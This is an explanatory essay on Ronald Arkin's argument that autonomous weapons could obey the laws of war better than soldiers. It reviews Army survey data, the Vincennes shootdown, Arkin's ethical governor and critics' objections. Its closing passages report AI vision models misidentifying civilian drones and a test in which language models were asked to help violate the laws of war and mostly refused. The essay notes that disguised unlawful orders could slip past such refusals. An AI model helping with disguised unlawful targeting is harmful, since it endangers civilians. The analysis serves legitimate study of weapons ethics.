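# Ronald Arkin's claim that robots could be more humane than human soldiers

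## What did Arkin claim, and how did the claim develop from 2009 to 2013?

From 2007 onwards, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that armed robots able to choose their own targets could one day obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, and that this would make civilians safer. His argument is among the best known in the dispute over whether states should ban such weapons.

Arkin had worked on military robotics for decades before he took up its ethics. He ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and in 2006 the US Army Research Office began funding his three-year project on robots that kill. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes the project's two aims as surveying what soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public thought of such machines, and building an artificial "conscience",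 meaning software that would keep a robot's use of force within the laws of war.

### The rules a robot would have to obey

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit how the parties to a war may fight, whoever started it. Much of this law protects noncombatants, the people who take no part in the fighting and whom no one may deliberately attack. Arkin told an interviewer for Italy's Fondazione Bassetti that he chose to work on a robot for warfare rather than, say, a robot babysitter "because the law is clear". He added that the situation to which a robot must apply the law is often far from clear.

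One job Arkin had in mind for robots was hunting snipers. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and aim only at the military targets. If a sniper is firing from an apartment window and a woman is filming him from the next one, the robot may aim only at the sniper, though from across the street both are figures holding something dark.

Proportionality is the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker seeks. Bombing the whole block to stop one sniper would break this rule because it would also kill the families inside. The law may allow a shot through his window that puts a neighbour at slight risk, even if the neighbour dies.

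If the sniper drops his rifle and comes out with his hands up, he is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, and the soldiers who could lawfully have killed him a minute earlier must hold their fire. A wounded or captured fighter can have the same protection.

### The claim and its limits

Arkin and Moshkina's thesis in *Lethality and Autonomous Robots* (2007) was that "robots can ultimately be more humane than human beings in military situations". They proposed calling such robots "humane-oids". In November 2008 Arkin told The New York Times, more plainly, that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". The publisher of his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) reprints that quotation in its publicity.

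Arkin (2015) later spelled out that he uses "humane" in a narrow sense, to mean better adherence to international humanitarian law, so a robot that killed lawful targets without pity would fully meet his standard if it never broke the rules.

Arkin switches between saying that robots could break the law less often than soldiers and saying that they could kill fewer civilians, but one can be true without the other. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he defines an atrocity as the killing of a noncombatant, either a civilian or a fighter who is hors de combat, and makes no exception for deaths that the rule of proportionality permits. Yet robots that never broke the law could still kill more civilians than soldiers do if commanders sent them on more attacks. Arkin told Fondazione Bassetti that he hoped to build in a stricter principle from the philosopher Michael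 Walzer, which would partly address this problem by requiring attackers to work to reduce the danger to civilians as well as not aim at them.

The claim is also comparative. In the 2010 article Arkin expected robots to behave more ethically than human soldiers, but not to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield". Many people want a higher standard than that. In his survey for the Army, 66% of respondents favoured higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations. The typical respondent was a well-educated Western man in his twenties or thirties, so these figures don't represent the general public. A robot that broke the law half as often as soldiers do would prove Arkin right but might still fall short of what most of these respondents wanted.

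The claim is also about the future. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare* (2009), Arkin wrote that robots would "ultimately" behave more humanely than people under the stress of combat, and added in parentheses that "ultimately" was the key word. He was more specific in a note for a public-radio audience, which he wrote shortly before his 2009 book came out and which appears on the website of The World (2013). He did not expect his results to be used in the near future, and pointed to "the so-called war after next".

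Finally, the thesis concerns conduct within a war (*jus in bello*), not the decision to start one (*jus ad bellum*). In the Army survey, 69% of respondents thought that robots would make it easier to start wars, and that concern would remain even if robots behaved perfectly in battle.

### Autonomy and bounded morality

*Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) gives what Arkin calls a roboticist's definition of autonomy, which is the ability to designate and engage a target without further human intervention once someone has given the system the task. The machine decides whether to shoot a particular person at a given moment, within a mission that a human has chosen. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon doesn't need free will or moral agency.

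Human Rights Watch, the New York advocacy group that became Arkin's main opponent, uses a different definition. Its term "fully autonomous weapon" also covers a system with a human supervisor, if the supervision is so limited that the weapon effectively runs alone. Arkin's definition includes weapons that armies already have. He lists the Phalanx, a ship's gun that finds, tracks and fires on incoming threats by itself, and even anti-tank mines. In 2013 he used such examples to argue that the horse was already "out of the barn". But a mine cannot follow the rule of distinction, so its existence is little evidence that anyone can build the law-abiding robot that his thesis requires.

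Arkin says such a robot would need "bounded morality", an idea for which he cites the machine ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. A system with bounded morality keeps to moral standards in the situations its designers built it for, and has no competence outside them. Arkin's examples are room clearing, operations against snipers and guarding a perimeter in Korea's demilitarised zone. A sentry robot in the zone would need the rules for a strip of land where few civilians go, but it wouldn't need to know how to treat a frightened family at a village checkpoint, because no commander should send it there.

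Confining the robot to set bounds makes the engineering easier, and it leaves part of the moral task to the commander, who has to keep the robot within them. Hard cases remain. If a deserter walks across the zone towards the sentry with his hands raised, the machine must recognise that he is surrendering, which Arkin counted among the unsolved problems.

Arkin narrowed the setting further in his note for The World. The robots would work alongside soldiers on specialised tasks rather than replace them one for one. They would be used in "total war scenarios", away from high concentrations of civilians, unlike much of what American forces were then doing in Iraq and Afghanistan. This restriction is prudent, but it somewhat weakens his argument. Robots can save few civilians where few are present, and his main evidence of misconduct by soldiers comes from Iraq, which was not the kind of war in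 which he proposed to use robots first.

### From the technical report to the policy argument

Arkin laid the groundwork in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a 117-page technical report from 2007, whose release the blog MountainRunner noted in *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007). The report is mostly engineering. Arkin proposed ways to add ethical constraints to an existing type of robot control system that combines deliberate planning with fast reactions, and a mechanism to tell human operators what they would be responsible for if they sent the robot out. In the conclusions, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), Arkin already aimed to build robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity", but he warned that these first steps were "very preliminary" and that it was too early to tell whether the venture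 would succeed.

*Ethical Robots in Warfare*, a four-page article in the spring 2009 issue of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, brought the thesis to a wider readership. Arkin explained why he expected robots to behave more humanely than soldiers, including that they would feel no fear or anger and would not need to protect themselves. He also listed eleven objections, including that it is unclear who is to blame when a robot errs, that governments may go to war more readily with fewer soldiers at risk, and that telling targets apart may be too hard for a machine. He did not answer each objection. He wrote that some were easier to dismiss than others and that bounded morality or good design would deal with some of the rest, but that he had no space for a full treatment.

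Arkin could leave the objections to other contributors to the magazine's special section, since by his own account many of them argued against him. In the same issue, the philosopher Robert Sparrow discussed arms control for robotic weapons in *Predators or Plowshares* (2009) and observed that distance greatly lowers the psychological barriers to killing. A year later, Arkin made the same point about drone crews in Nevada who bomb Afghanistan, and concluded that designers should build restraint into the technology.

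*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, published in the Journal of Military Ethics in 2010, gives nearly the same list of reasons as in 2009, but more than half of the article now deals with human failings. Arkin reviews a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, studies of Vietnam veterans, and people's motives for killing civilians, from revenge to profit. He concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings, even with training, to follow the laws of war amid the horror of the battlefield. Evidence about soldiers can show that the standard a robot has to meet is low, but it can't show that a robot can meet it. The article adds little to the technical report on that question.

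Events then made the thesis politically relevant. On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively in *Losing Humanity*, a report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Two days later the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. In *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, the Harvard clinic described the directive as the first public policy on the subject by any country, and said it generally prohibited the use of fully autonomous weapons for five to ten years but had loopholes. In April 2013 a coalition of advocacy groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In May Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented his report of 9 April in Geneva and, as Human Rights Watch recounts in *Shaking the Foundations*, called for national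 moratoria.

Arkin responded that July with *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* in AISB Quarterly, citing the Human Rights Watch report, the directive and Heyns. He had earlier presented his claim as a research hypothesis, and he now used it to support a position on what governments should do. He argued that a ban was premature, that a moratorium was acceptable, and that there might even be a moral duty to use robots if they could be made to outperform soldiers.

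### What changed between the texts

Throughout this work, Arkin assumes that wars will go on and that autonomous weapons will take part in them whether or not he helps. He never ruled out a ban. He told Fondazione Bassetti that he was "not averse" to one but did not expect it soon, and he was still saying so in 2013. He also remained cautious about how soon robots could reach the goal, writing in the 2013 essay that they can, "but not soon and not easily".

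Arkin grew more confident that robots could be more humane than human soldiers, but more modest about his own software. In the 2007 technical report, he wrote that it was too early to tell whether the idea would work. He repeated that sentence in the 2010 article but also said he was "convinced", and by 2013 he saw "no fundamental scientific barriers". He had described his software in the 2007 report as "the beginnings of an ethical robotic warfighter". In the 2013 essay, he wrote of "baby-steps", said the prototype had run only in simulation, and acknowledged that other approaches might prove far better.

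Arkin also changed his list of unsolved problems, which may be the most telling revision. His 2007 conclusions listed four, all to do with encoding rules, constraining behaviour and assigning responsibility. The 2010 article repeated them almost word for word and added a fifth, software that can tell combatants from noncombatants. By 2013 the examples he chose to mention were recognising targets on the spot and recognising people who are hors de combat. His remark about the clarity of the law shows he knew from the start that reading the situation was hard, but it took him some years to put perception first.

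The group of soldiers Arkin compared robots with also varied. In 2009 he wrote that robots might follow the law better than "most soldiers possibly can". In 2010 the comparison was with what human soldiers "are capable of performing", which sounds like all of them, and in 2013 he blamed the atrocities on "a significant subset". These are different tests, because a robot could behave better than the average soldier in an army and still do worse than the disciplined unit it joins.

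Bounded morality grew the most in importance. In the technical report, Arkin used the term for a kind of reasoning the software would need, and in 2009 he used it to reply briefly to critics. In the 2013 essay, it is a condition of his claim. He expects robots to outperform soldiers if armies use them in narrow, bounded situations, as a supplement to human troops, and introduce them gradually. He also says armies should not start with counterinsurgency, the typical conflict of the day.

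The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum later brought the argument to a larger audience in a shortened, less careful version, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*. It kept the possible moral imperative, the reference to bounded morality and the objection to a ban, but dropped the baby steps and the admission that no one could ever expect these systems to be perfectly ethical.

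## How badly do soldiers behave, and what does the 2006 survey show?

Arkin's main evidence on soldiers' conduct is a 2006 survey by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV). The Army Surgeon General's office set up the team at the request of the commanding general in Iraq, and it worked from 28 August to 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). Its job was to assess the troops' mental health and the care available to them. Commanders also asked it to examine ethical conduct, which no earlier team had done, so that they could improve training, according to Harben's Army press release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007).

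Colonel Carl Castro of the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research and two colleagues collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. Team members and other military specialists wrote the ethics questions for the survey. *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), the U.S. Army Medical Command's report on the following year's survey, acknowledges that nobody had validated the questions.

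### What the troops reported

| Share who agreed or answered yes | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture is acceptable if it will save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture is acceptable to get information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a noncombatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
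| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| I would report a comrade for needlessly damaging property | 43% | 30% |
| I faced ethical situations in which I didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The last two rows come from Arkin, and the others come from a statement on the survey by the advocacy group Human Rights First. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007), from the military's own news service, confirms the main results. It gives the same 47% and 38%, and says that more than a third of troops would allow torture to save a comrade. About 10% of troops said they had mistreated noncombatants.

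Arkin copied the published figures correctly, but some of them may be wrong. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues give different figures for the same 2006 survey in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011). They write that 44% of soldiers, not 55%, would report a comrade for injuring or killing a noncombatant, and that 31%, not 43%, would do so for property damage. They don't explain the difference. By their figures, soldiers were barely more willing than Marines to report the injury or killing of a noncombatant, which would make Arkin's point slightly stronger.

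"Mistreatment" covers a wide range of acts. Harben's release defines it as needlessly damaging or destroying Iraqi property, or needlessly hitting or kicking a noncombatant, and Wood adds stealing. Warner and colleagues separate the acts for soldiers: 13% admitted damaging property and 6% admitted needlessly hitting or kicking a noncombatant. They also report that 37% had insulted or cursed noncombatants to their faces. The 13% is higher than the 10% the Army announced for all mistreatment, and the releases don't explain this either. The 6% figure is bad, but the 10% figure on its own could suggest more violence than there was.

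The Army's leaders disagreed about how seriously to take the survey's findings. Major General Gale Pollock, the acting surgeon general, told reporters that anger was a normal reaction and that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* (Wood, 2007) includes her statement but also reports that 10% said they had mistreated people or property, which contradicts her. General David Petraeus, who by then commanded the forces in Iraq, wrote to his troops that the results concerned him and warned them not to let their emotions after a comrade's death lead to "hasty, illegal actions" (Wood, 2007).

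The link between anger and mistreatment matters most to Arkin's argument, since a robot would have no anger. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those with low levels. The same was true of troops who had seen heavy combat and of those who screened positive for a mental health problem.

### What the survey can't show

MHAT IV did not measure atrocities in Arkin's sense, the killing of noncombatants. The survey team asked five questions about unethical behaviour, but none was about whether the soldier or anyone in his unit had unlawfully killed someone. The closest were about the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force. Among soldiers, 11% said that members of their unit "modified" these rules to accomplish the mission, and 6% said that members "ignored" them. But rules of engagement can be stricter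 than the law, so breaking them isn't always a war crime. The percentages also don't show how many incidents there were, because ten men in a platoon may all be reporting the same one.

The answers on attitudes are even weaker evidence. The Medical Command's report notes that attitudes predict behaviour poorly, so it concentrates on what soldiers said they had done. Soldiers also answered on a five-point scale, so the 53% who didn't agree that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect include some who chose the neutral middle option. Self-reports, by contrast, probably understate mistreatment, because even on an anonymous form some soldiers will hide what they did, or will have persuaded themselves that kicking a man was "necessary".

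The respondents came mostly from American combat brigades in Iraq during one especially violent year of the counterinsurgency. They can't represent soldiers in general, or even all American troops in Iraq.

The cause of the misconduct is also unclear. In its report to Congress, the Department of Defense said that no one had established that mental health problems lead to ethics violations, and that it was more likely that some troops later feel guilt or depression about what they have done. The department had an interest in saying so, but later research partly supports it. Warner and colleagues found that post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) no longer predicted mistreatment of noncombatants after they accounted for how much combat a soldier had seen. *Unethical Battlefield Conduct Reported by Soldiers Serving in the Iraq War* (2013) likewise reports only a slight association between unethical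 conduct and PTSD (a coefficient of 0.04), compared with 0.13 for fighting, 0.14 for witnessing atrocities and 0.30 for aggression.

This is fairly good news for Arkin, whose argument is about anger rather than illness. But aggression may describe the misconduct as much as cause it, since a soldier who kicks civilians is likely to score high on aggression whatever made him do it. Combat can't be the whole explanation either. To compare 2006 and 2007 fairly, the Medical Command adjusted its figures to those of a junior enlisted man nine months into his tour. The adjusted share of soldiers who had come under attack or ambush fell from 66% to 52%, but reported mistreatment did not fall.

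### Does training work?

Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in battle, "even when trained". He is right if he means that some soldiers will always break the law, and the Department of Defense agrees that no training can completely prevent violations. His conclusion could also mean that the ordinary soldier will break the law, but the survey doesn't support that, because 94% of soldiers did not report hitting or kicking anyone.

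The phrase "even when trained" also depends on the quality of the training. In 2006 about 80% of soldiers said they had received training in the ethical treatment of noncombatants, so the misconduct in MHAT IV occurred among mostly trained troops. But that training may have been poor. Clark (2009), a Marine major, wrote in *The Importance of Combat Ethics Training* that the Marines' ethics teaching had become stagnant before 2006. After the survey, the Marine Corps raised the time its recruits spend on "core values" from 14 hours to 41.5.

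The next survey, MHAT V, found little improvement. Between 2006 and autumn 2007, the share of soldiers who said they had damaged property rose from 10.9% to 13.6%, and the share who said they had hit or kicked someone rose from 5.3% to 6.1%. These figures are adjusted, and neither change was statistically significant. Soldiers had become less willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing a noncombatant. The one clear improvement was a fall from 10% to 7.4% in the share who said their unit modified the rules of engagement. According to Warner and colleagues, the Army still had no systematic programme of ethics training by the middle of 2007.

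An American general in Iraq then ordered such training. Warner and colleagues assessed it in an infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers, who took it between December 2007 and January 2008, seven to eight months into a 15-month tour. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Officers taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, and so on down to the small groups that fought together. With leaders working from a script, the groups watched clips from war films, including a scene from *Platoon* in which soldiers attack villagers in a rage, and discussed what they would do.

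The researchers took their pre-training figures from 397 soldiers in the brigade who had answered the 2007 survey. About three months after the training, they randomly selected 500 soldiers from the same brigade, and 421 agreed to fill in an anonymous questionnaire.

| Soldiers who said that they... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| had needlessly damaged property | 13.6% | 5.0% |
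| had needlessly hit or kicked a noncombatant | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| had seen a comrade mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing a noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |

These are large changes for about an hour of discussion, and they came even though the brigade had seen more fighting by the second questionnaire. However, the fall in hitting and kicking, the most serious act on the list, could have been due to chance (p = 0.09), and how often units modified or ignored the rules of engagement did not change significantly.

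The study also had no comparison group, since every soldier in the brigade was supposed to take the training. The questionnaires were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't follow individuals. Soldiers may have repeated the answers their own commanders had just told them were right. The investigators worked for the military they were assessing, and they didn't check whether the effect lasted beyond a few months.

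Timing might also explain some of the improvement. The second questionnaire came roughly 11 months into the tour, and MHAT V found that misconduct tends to rise for the first nine or ten months and then decline, whatever the level of combat. Warner and colleagues reply that, across all the soldiers in the 2007 survey, more time in Iraq was associated with more misconduct, which makes it hard to attribute the whole improvement to timing.

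The result is far from proof that training works, but it relies on the same kind of self-report as MHAT IV, often on the same questions. Anyone who accepts those answers as evidence that soldiers behave badly should also give them some weight as evidence that soldiers can behave better. The standard Arkin's robots must beat therefore isn't fixed. If an army used film clips and a script to cut needless property damage by more than half, it would have raised that standard long before any robot was ready to meet it.

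### Vietnam, Marshall and the reluctance to kill

Arkin also cites a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans by Strayer and Ellenhorn. All the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. Arkin calls these numbers "staggering". They fit the later finding that misconduct is associated with heavy combat, but they include witnesses as well as killers, so a single killing can add many men to the total.

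Arkin then cites S.L.A. Marshall, an Army historian who claimed in 1947 that only about 15% of American infantrymen in the Second World War had fired at the enemy in a given engagement, though 80% had the chance. Historians have long disputed whether Marshall ever gathered the data for this, a dispute Arkin doesn't mention. He also cites a study that found half of the F-86 fighter pilots in the Korean War never fired their guns.

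Even if these figures are right, they may not help Arkin's case. They suggest that many soldiers are reluctant to kill, which is a military argument for robots, but a soldier who can't bring himself to shoot an enemy probably can't bring himself to shoot a civilian either. This reluctance restrains soldiers in cases that no rule covers and when an officer gives an unlawful order. A robot would lack it unless engineers built in a substitute. A fair comparison therefore has to count the deaths that soldiers' hesitation prevents as well as those that their rage causes.

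### Anger, orders and mistakes

Arkin's own lists of causes suggest that emotion explains only part of the harm to civilians. Three of the eleven reasons he lists for war crimes are plainly emotional: revenge after heavy losses, frustration, and pleasure in the power to kill. Several others are failures of organisation, such as weak leadership after frequent changes of command, poor training, unclear orders, too few troops, and pressure from above for a high body count. A robot wouldn't want revenge, but it could still receive an unclear order or serve a commander who needs a high body count.

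Arkin takes a second list of reasons why civilians are killed from Hugo Slim's work. It includes profit, revenge, recklessness, punishing a population into compliance, helping to win the war, and eliminating people who might become fighters later. Arkin answers that artificial intelligence doesn't reason in these ways and probably never will. But that is irrelevant when the killing is policy, because a government that wants to terrorise a town only needs weapons that follow its orders, and it would also control the robots' rules.

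Policy may even explain some of the attitudes in MHAT IV. Human Rights First blamed the troops' views about torture on senior civilian leaders, who had told commanders to "take the gloves off" and had been evasive about what counted as torture.

Slim's list also includes reluctant killing, which covers accidents, human error and collateral damage. Machines make errors too, so whether robots would reduce these deaths depends on how well they perceive and judge a scene. Evidence about angry soldiers doesn't help answer that. Arkin doesn't estimate what share of civilian deaths comes from emotion, policy or error. Without such an estimate, nobody can say how many lives robots would save just by lacking emotion. The number could be small if most civilians die in attacks that commanders planned and approved.

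### The wrong war

This evidence also comes from counterinsurgency, which Arkin doesn't want to be the first use of his robots. The troops in MHAT IV were fighting insurgents who hid among civilians, and much of what they admitted to, such as cursing people and breaking their belongings, comes from daily contact with a population. Arkin lists "no clearly defined enemy" among the causes of war crimes. That cause would be weaker in a war between two uniformed armies, and soldiers might behave better than they did in Iraq.

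They might also behave worse in other ways, for instance towards prisoners. Arkin quotes the historian Joanna Bourke, who wrote that atrocious behaviour was a feature of combat in both world wars, but he gives no rates for those wars. Of the jobs he proposes for robots, room clearing best matches the evidence, since over a quarter of the soldiers in Warner's brigade had cleared or searched buildings. A robot clearing rooms is also likely to meet frightened families. A sentry robot in Korea's demilitarised zone should be compared with the human sentries there, and MHAT IV has no information on how often those sentries shoot someone they shouldn't.

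## Why would a robot behave better than a soldier?

Arkin gives six reasons to expect that robots will eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot would not need to protect itself, could carry better sensors, would feel no anger or fear, would not distort new information to fit its expectations, could combine information faster, and could report its human comrades' crimes. He offers these as predictions, "despite the current state of the art".

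### Waiting, seeing and reporting

A soldier who can't tell whether the figure in a doorway is armed may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait, because no soldier dies if it is destroyed. Arkin calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy, and it would mean taking risks for civilians that only a quarter of the troops in the 2006 survey said they would take. The robot would have to estimate its own uncertainty. If it worked beside soldiers, as Arkin proposes, waiting could also endanger them, which would bring back some of the pressure to shoot early. A remotely operated robot has the same advantage, since its operator is safe too, so this argument supports taking soldiers out of danger more than it supports letting robots decide when to shoot.

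Arkin also expects robots to carry acoustic and seismic sensors and radar that works through walls, though armies can give these to soldiers too. The sensors would prevent mistakes that soldiers make because they can't see enough, provided the robot interprets the readings correctly. Radar might show four people in a room without showing that they are a family.

The absence of anger is the easiest advantage to deliver, because no existing machine gets angry. In the 2006 survey, angry troops were more likely to report mistreating noncombatants, which gives some support to the idea that removing anger would help. But a machine without anger also has no pity, and one of the main objections to Arkin's argument is based on that.

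A robot is meant to handle information overload better than a soldier because it could combine reports from distant sensors and human sources far faster before firing. The reports would have to be accurate and independent of each other, because five reports that repeat one informant's false claim only make it look certain. Fast decisions also leave people less time to notice an error.

Monitoring would address soldiers' reluctance to report each other. A robot in the squad could record what everyone did, and soldiers might behave better knowing they were being recorded. This may be the most achievable of the six, but an unarmed camera can do the same job. The recording helps only if it reaches someone willing to act on it. Soldiers may also not trust a robot that informs on them, and Arkin lists "squad cohesion" among the counterarguments.

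### The Vincennes and scenario fulfilment

Arkin's last reason is that robots could avoid scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to read new information as confirming what they already expect. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Navy's inquiry, published in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), reconstructed the events from the Vincennes's data tapes. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military. A sailor picked up an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left his equipment set to the airfield while the airliner flew away, so the signal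 probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced that the airliner was an F-14.

Another sailor then reported several times that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain passed this on without checking his own console. The captain fired about seven minutes after the ship first detected the plane. Navy medical experts suggested that scenario fulfilment might explain the false reports.

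The tapes support Arkin's claim. They show the airliner climbing throughout and sending only a civilian signal. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer alone.

However, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the false altitude was decisive. Even without the F-14 report, he wrote, the crew would have treated the plane as "unidentified assumed hostile", because it came from a military airfield, flew straight at the ship and did not answer warnings. The ship's Aegis combat system could track aircraft but could not identify their type. If Crowe was right, a machine with accurate data and the same rules might also have fired. An unmanned ship could have risked waiting, but only because it had no crew to protect. Crowe was defending the captain, though, and the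 general who commanded American forces in the region thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

According to *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, correctly judged the plane to be an airliner. He didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed its more advanced radar gave it a better picture. Cox also writes that the Vincennes's computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet that was descending. When the Vincennes's captain asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. This is hard to reconcile with the 1988 report, which says that no track crossover occurred on the ships' data link. If Cox is right, bad software design caused part of what Arkin blames on human psychology.

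The frigate captain's silence resembles automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy for this bias in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They trusted the algorithm more appropriately than comparable members of the public did. This suggests that training may help, although a 12-minute survey can't reproduce the stress on the Vincennes. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of the opposite error, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer, but the official report contradicts this.

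Machines can also treat weak evidence as confirmation. In the simulation in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), AI models defend an area against drones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mistook a civilian quadcopter for a hostile one and cited its propeller guards as a reason. Each of the three vision models tested made at least one such mistake. They were small models, and better ones have since overtaken them, but stress played no part in their mistakes.

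### How the ethical governor works

A calm robot still needs a mechanism to make it follow the law. Arkin's solution is the ethical governor, a software component that checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules and blocks any that break them. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presents the design and a prototype.

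The governor sits between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack. It receives the proposed action and the available information about the target and its surroundings. It first checks the prohibitions, such as the rule against attacking a hospital, and blocks the attack if it violates any of them. It then checks for an obligation, meaning a rule or order for this mission that calls for the attack. If there is none, the robot holds its fire, even if nothing prohibits the attack.

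If the attack passes both checks, the governor estimates the collateral damage. It compares the available weapons and firing positions to find the option that will hit the target with the least harm to civilians, and it weighs that harm against the target's military importance. If every option would do too much harm, the robot again holds its fire.

In the formal notation, P<sub>l-ethical</sub> is the set of permissible lethal responses. The governor replaces any response outside this set with the "null response", which means not firing. It then notifies the robot's planning software, which can look for another approach, and reports to the operator which constraint the attack might have broken.

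Arkin also proposed a variable called V<sub>guilt</sub>, which rises each time the robot appears to have violated its ethical rules. Once it passes a set maximum, P<sub>l-ethical</sub> becomes empty and the robot stops firing. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman compare this to a thermostat. In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), they argue that words such as "guilt" make the software sound more capable than it is, and that "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name.

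All of these checks depend on correct information about the target. Suppose a robot is hunting the sniper in the apartment window while a woman films him, and it mistakes her phone for a rifle. The governor finds no prohibition on shooting her, because its data list her as a combatant, and it finds an obligation to shoot, because the mission is to shoot snipers. It then selects a small, accurate round to spare the neighbours, and the robot kills a civilian even though every rule has worked.

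Designers can require high confidence before the robot fires, but a system can be both confident and wrong. Arkin and colleagues tested the prototype only in simulation. Simulation can show whether the software applies its rules correctly, but not whether it would get accurate information from a robot on a real street.

### Distinction and proportionality

Sharkey and Suchman doubt that robots can supply those facts. They write that sensors can detect that something is human but "cannot tell us much else". They also argue that programmers have no usable definition of a civilian. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as anyone who isn't a combatant.

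This argument is weaker than it was in 2013, because engineers can now train a system on examples instead of writing out a definition. But a person's legal status often depends on what he is doing and why. A better camera may not show whether a man digging beside a road at night is planting a bomb or repairing a drain.

Arkin's answer is bounded morality, which means that armies would use robots only where the cases they handle badly are rare. Even Robert Sparrow, who wants autonomous weapons banned, partly agrees. He writes in *Robots and Respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in "specific restricted domains" is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged. That seems more plausible for a missile hunting warships at sea than for a robot clearing rooms, though Arkin includes room clearing among his examples.

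Proportionality raises a separate difficulty. Sharkey and Suchman distinguish the "easy" problem of choosing the weapon and aim that will do the least harm to civilians from the "hard" problem of deciding whether the attack is worth that harm. The governor addresses the easy problem by searching through weapons and firing positions, but for the hard one it needs a figure for how much the target matters.

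A commander could supply that figure in advance and leave the machine to estimate the harm. This is reasonable for a short mission against a fixed target. But a bridge that is worth a great deal may be worth nothing a few hours later, once the enemy has crossed it. Someone would have to keep the figure up to date, or the machine would have to make the judgment that Sharkey and Suchman say only a responsible commander should make.

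### Compassion and the right to refuse

Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that removing emotion also removes a protection for civilians. Soldiers who feel compassion may hold back from killing or refuse a cruel order. A dictator has to worry that troops will disobey an order to fire on a crowd, but he would not have that worry with robots.

Arkin replies that a robot that strictly follows the laws of war "does exhibit compassion" (quoted by Sharkey and Suchman), because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. This is partly right, since a wounded prisoner cares more about not being shot than about what his captor feels. But a robot that only followed the law would carry out many legal killings that a compassionate soldier might not, such as shooting an enemy conscript while he is bathing.

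Arkin argues that a robot could refuse cruel orders. The governor would block an unlawful attack even if a commander had ordered it, and the robot would not fear punishment for disobeying. Arkin acknowledges that armies may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse, but says there are good answers to such concerns.

Current AI models can refuse some unlawful orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight language models received 322 requests for help in violating the laws of war. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests, but the requests were openly unlawful, and a real commander could disguise an unlawful order.

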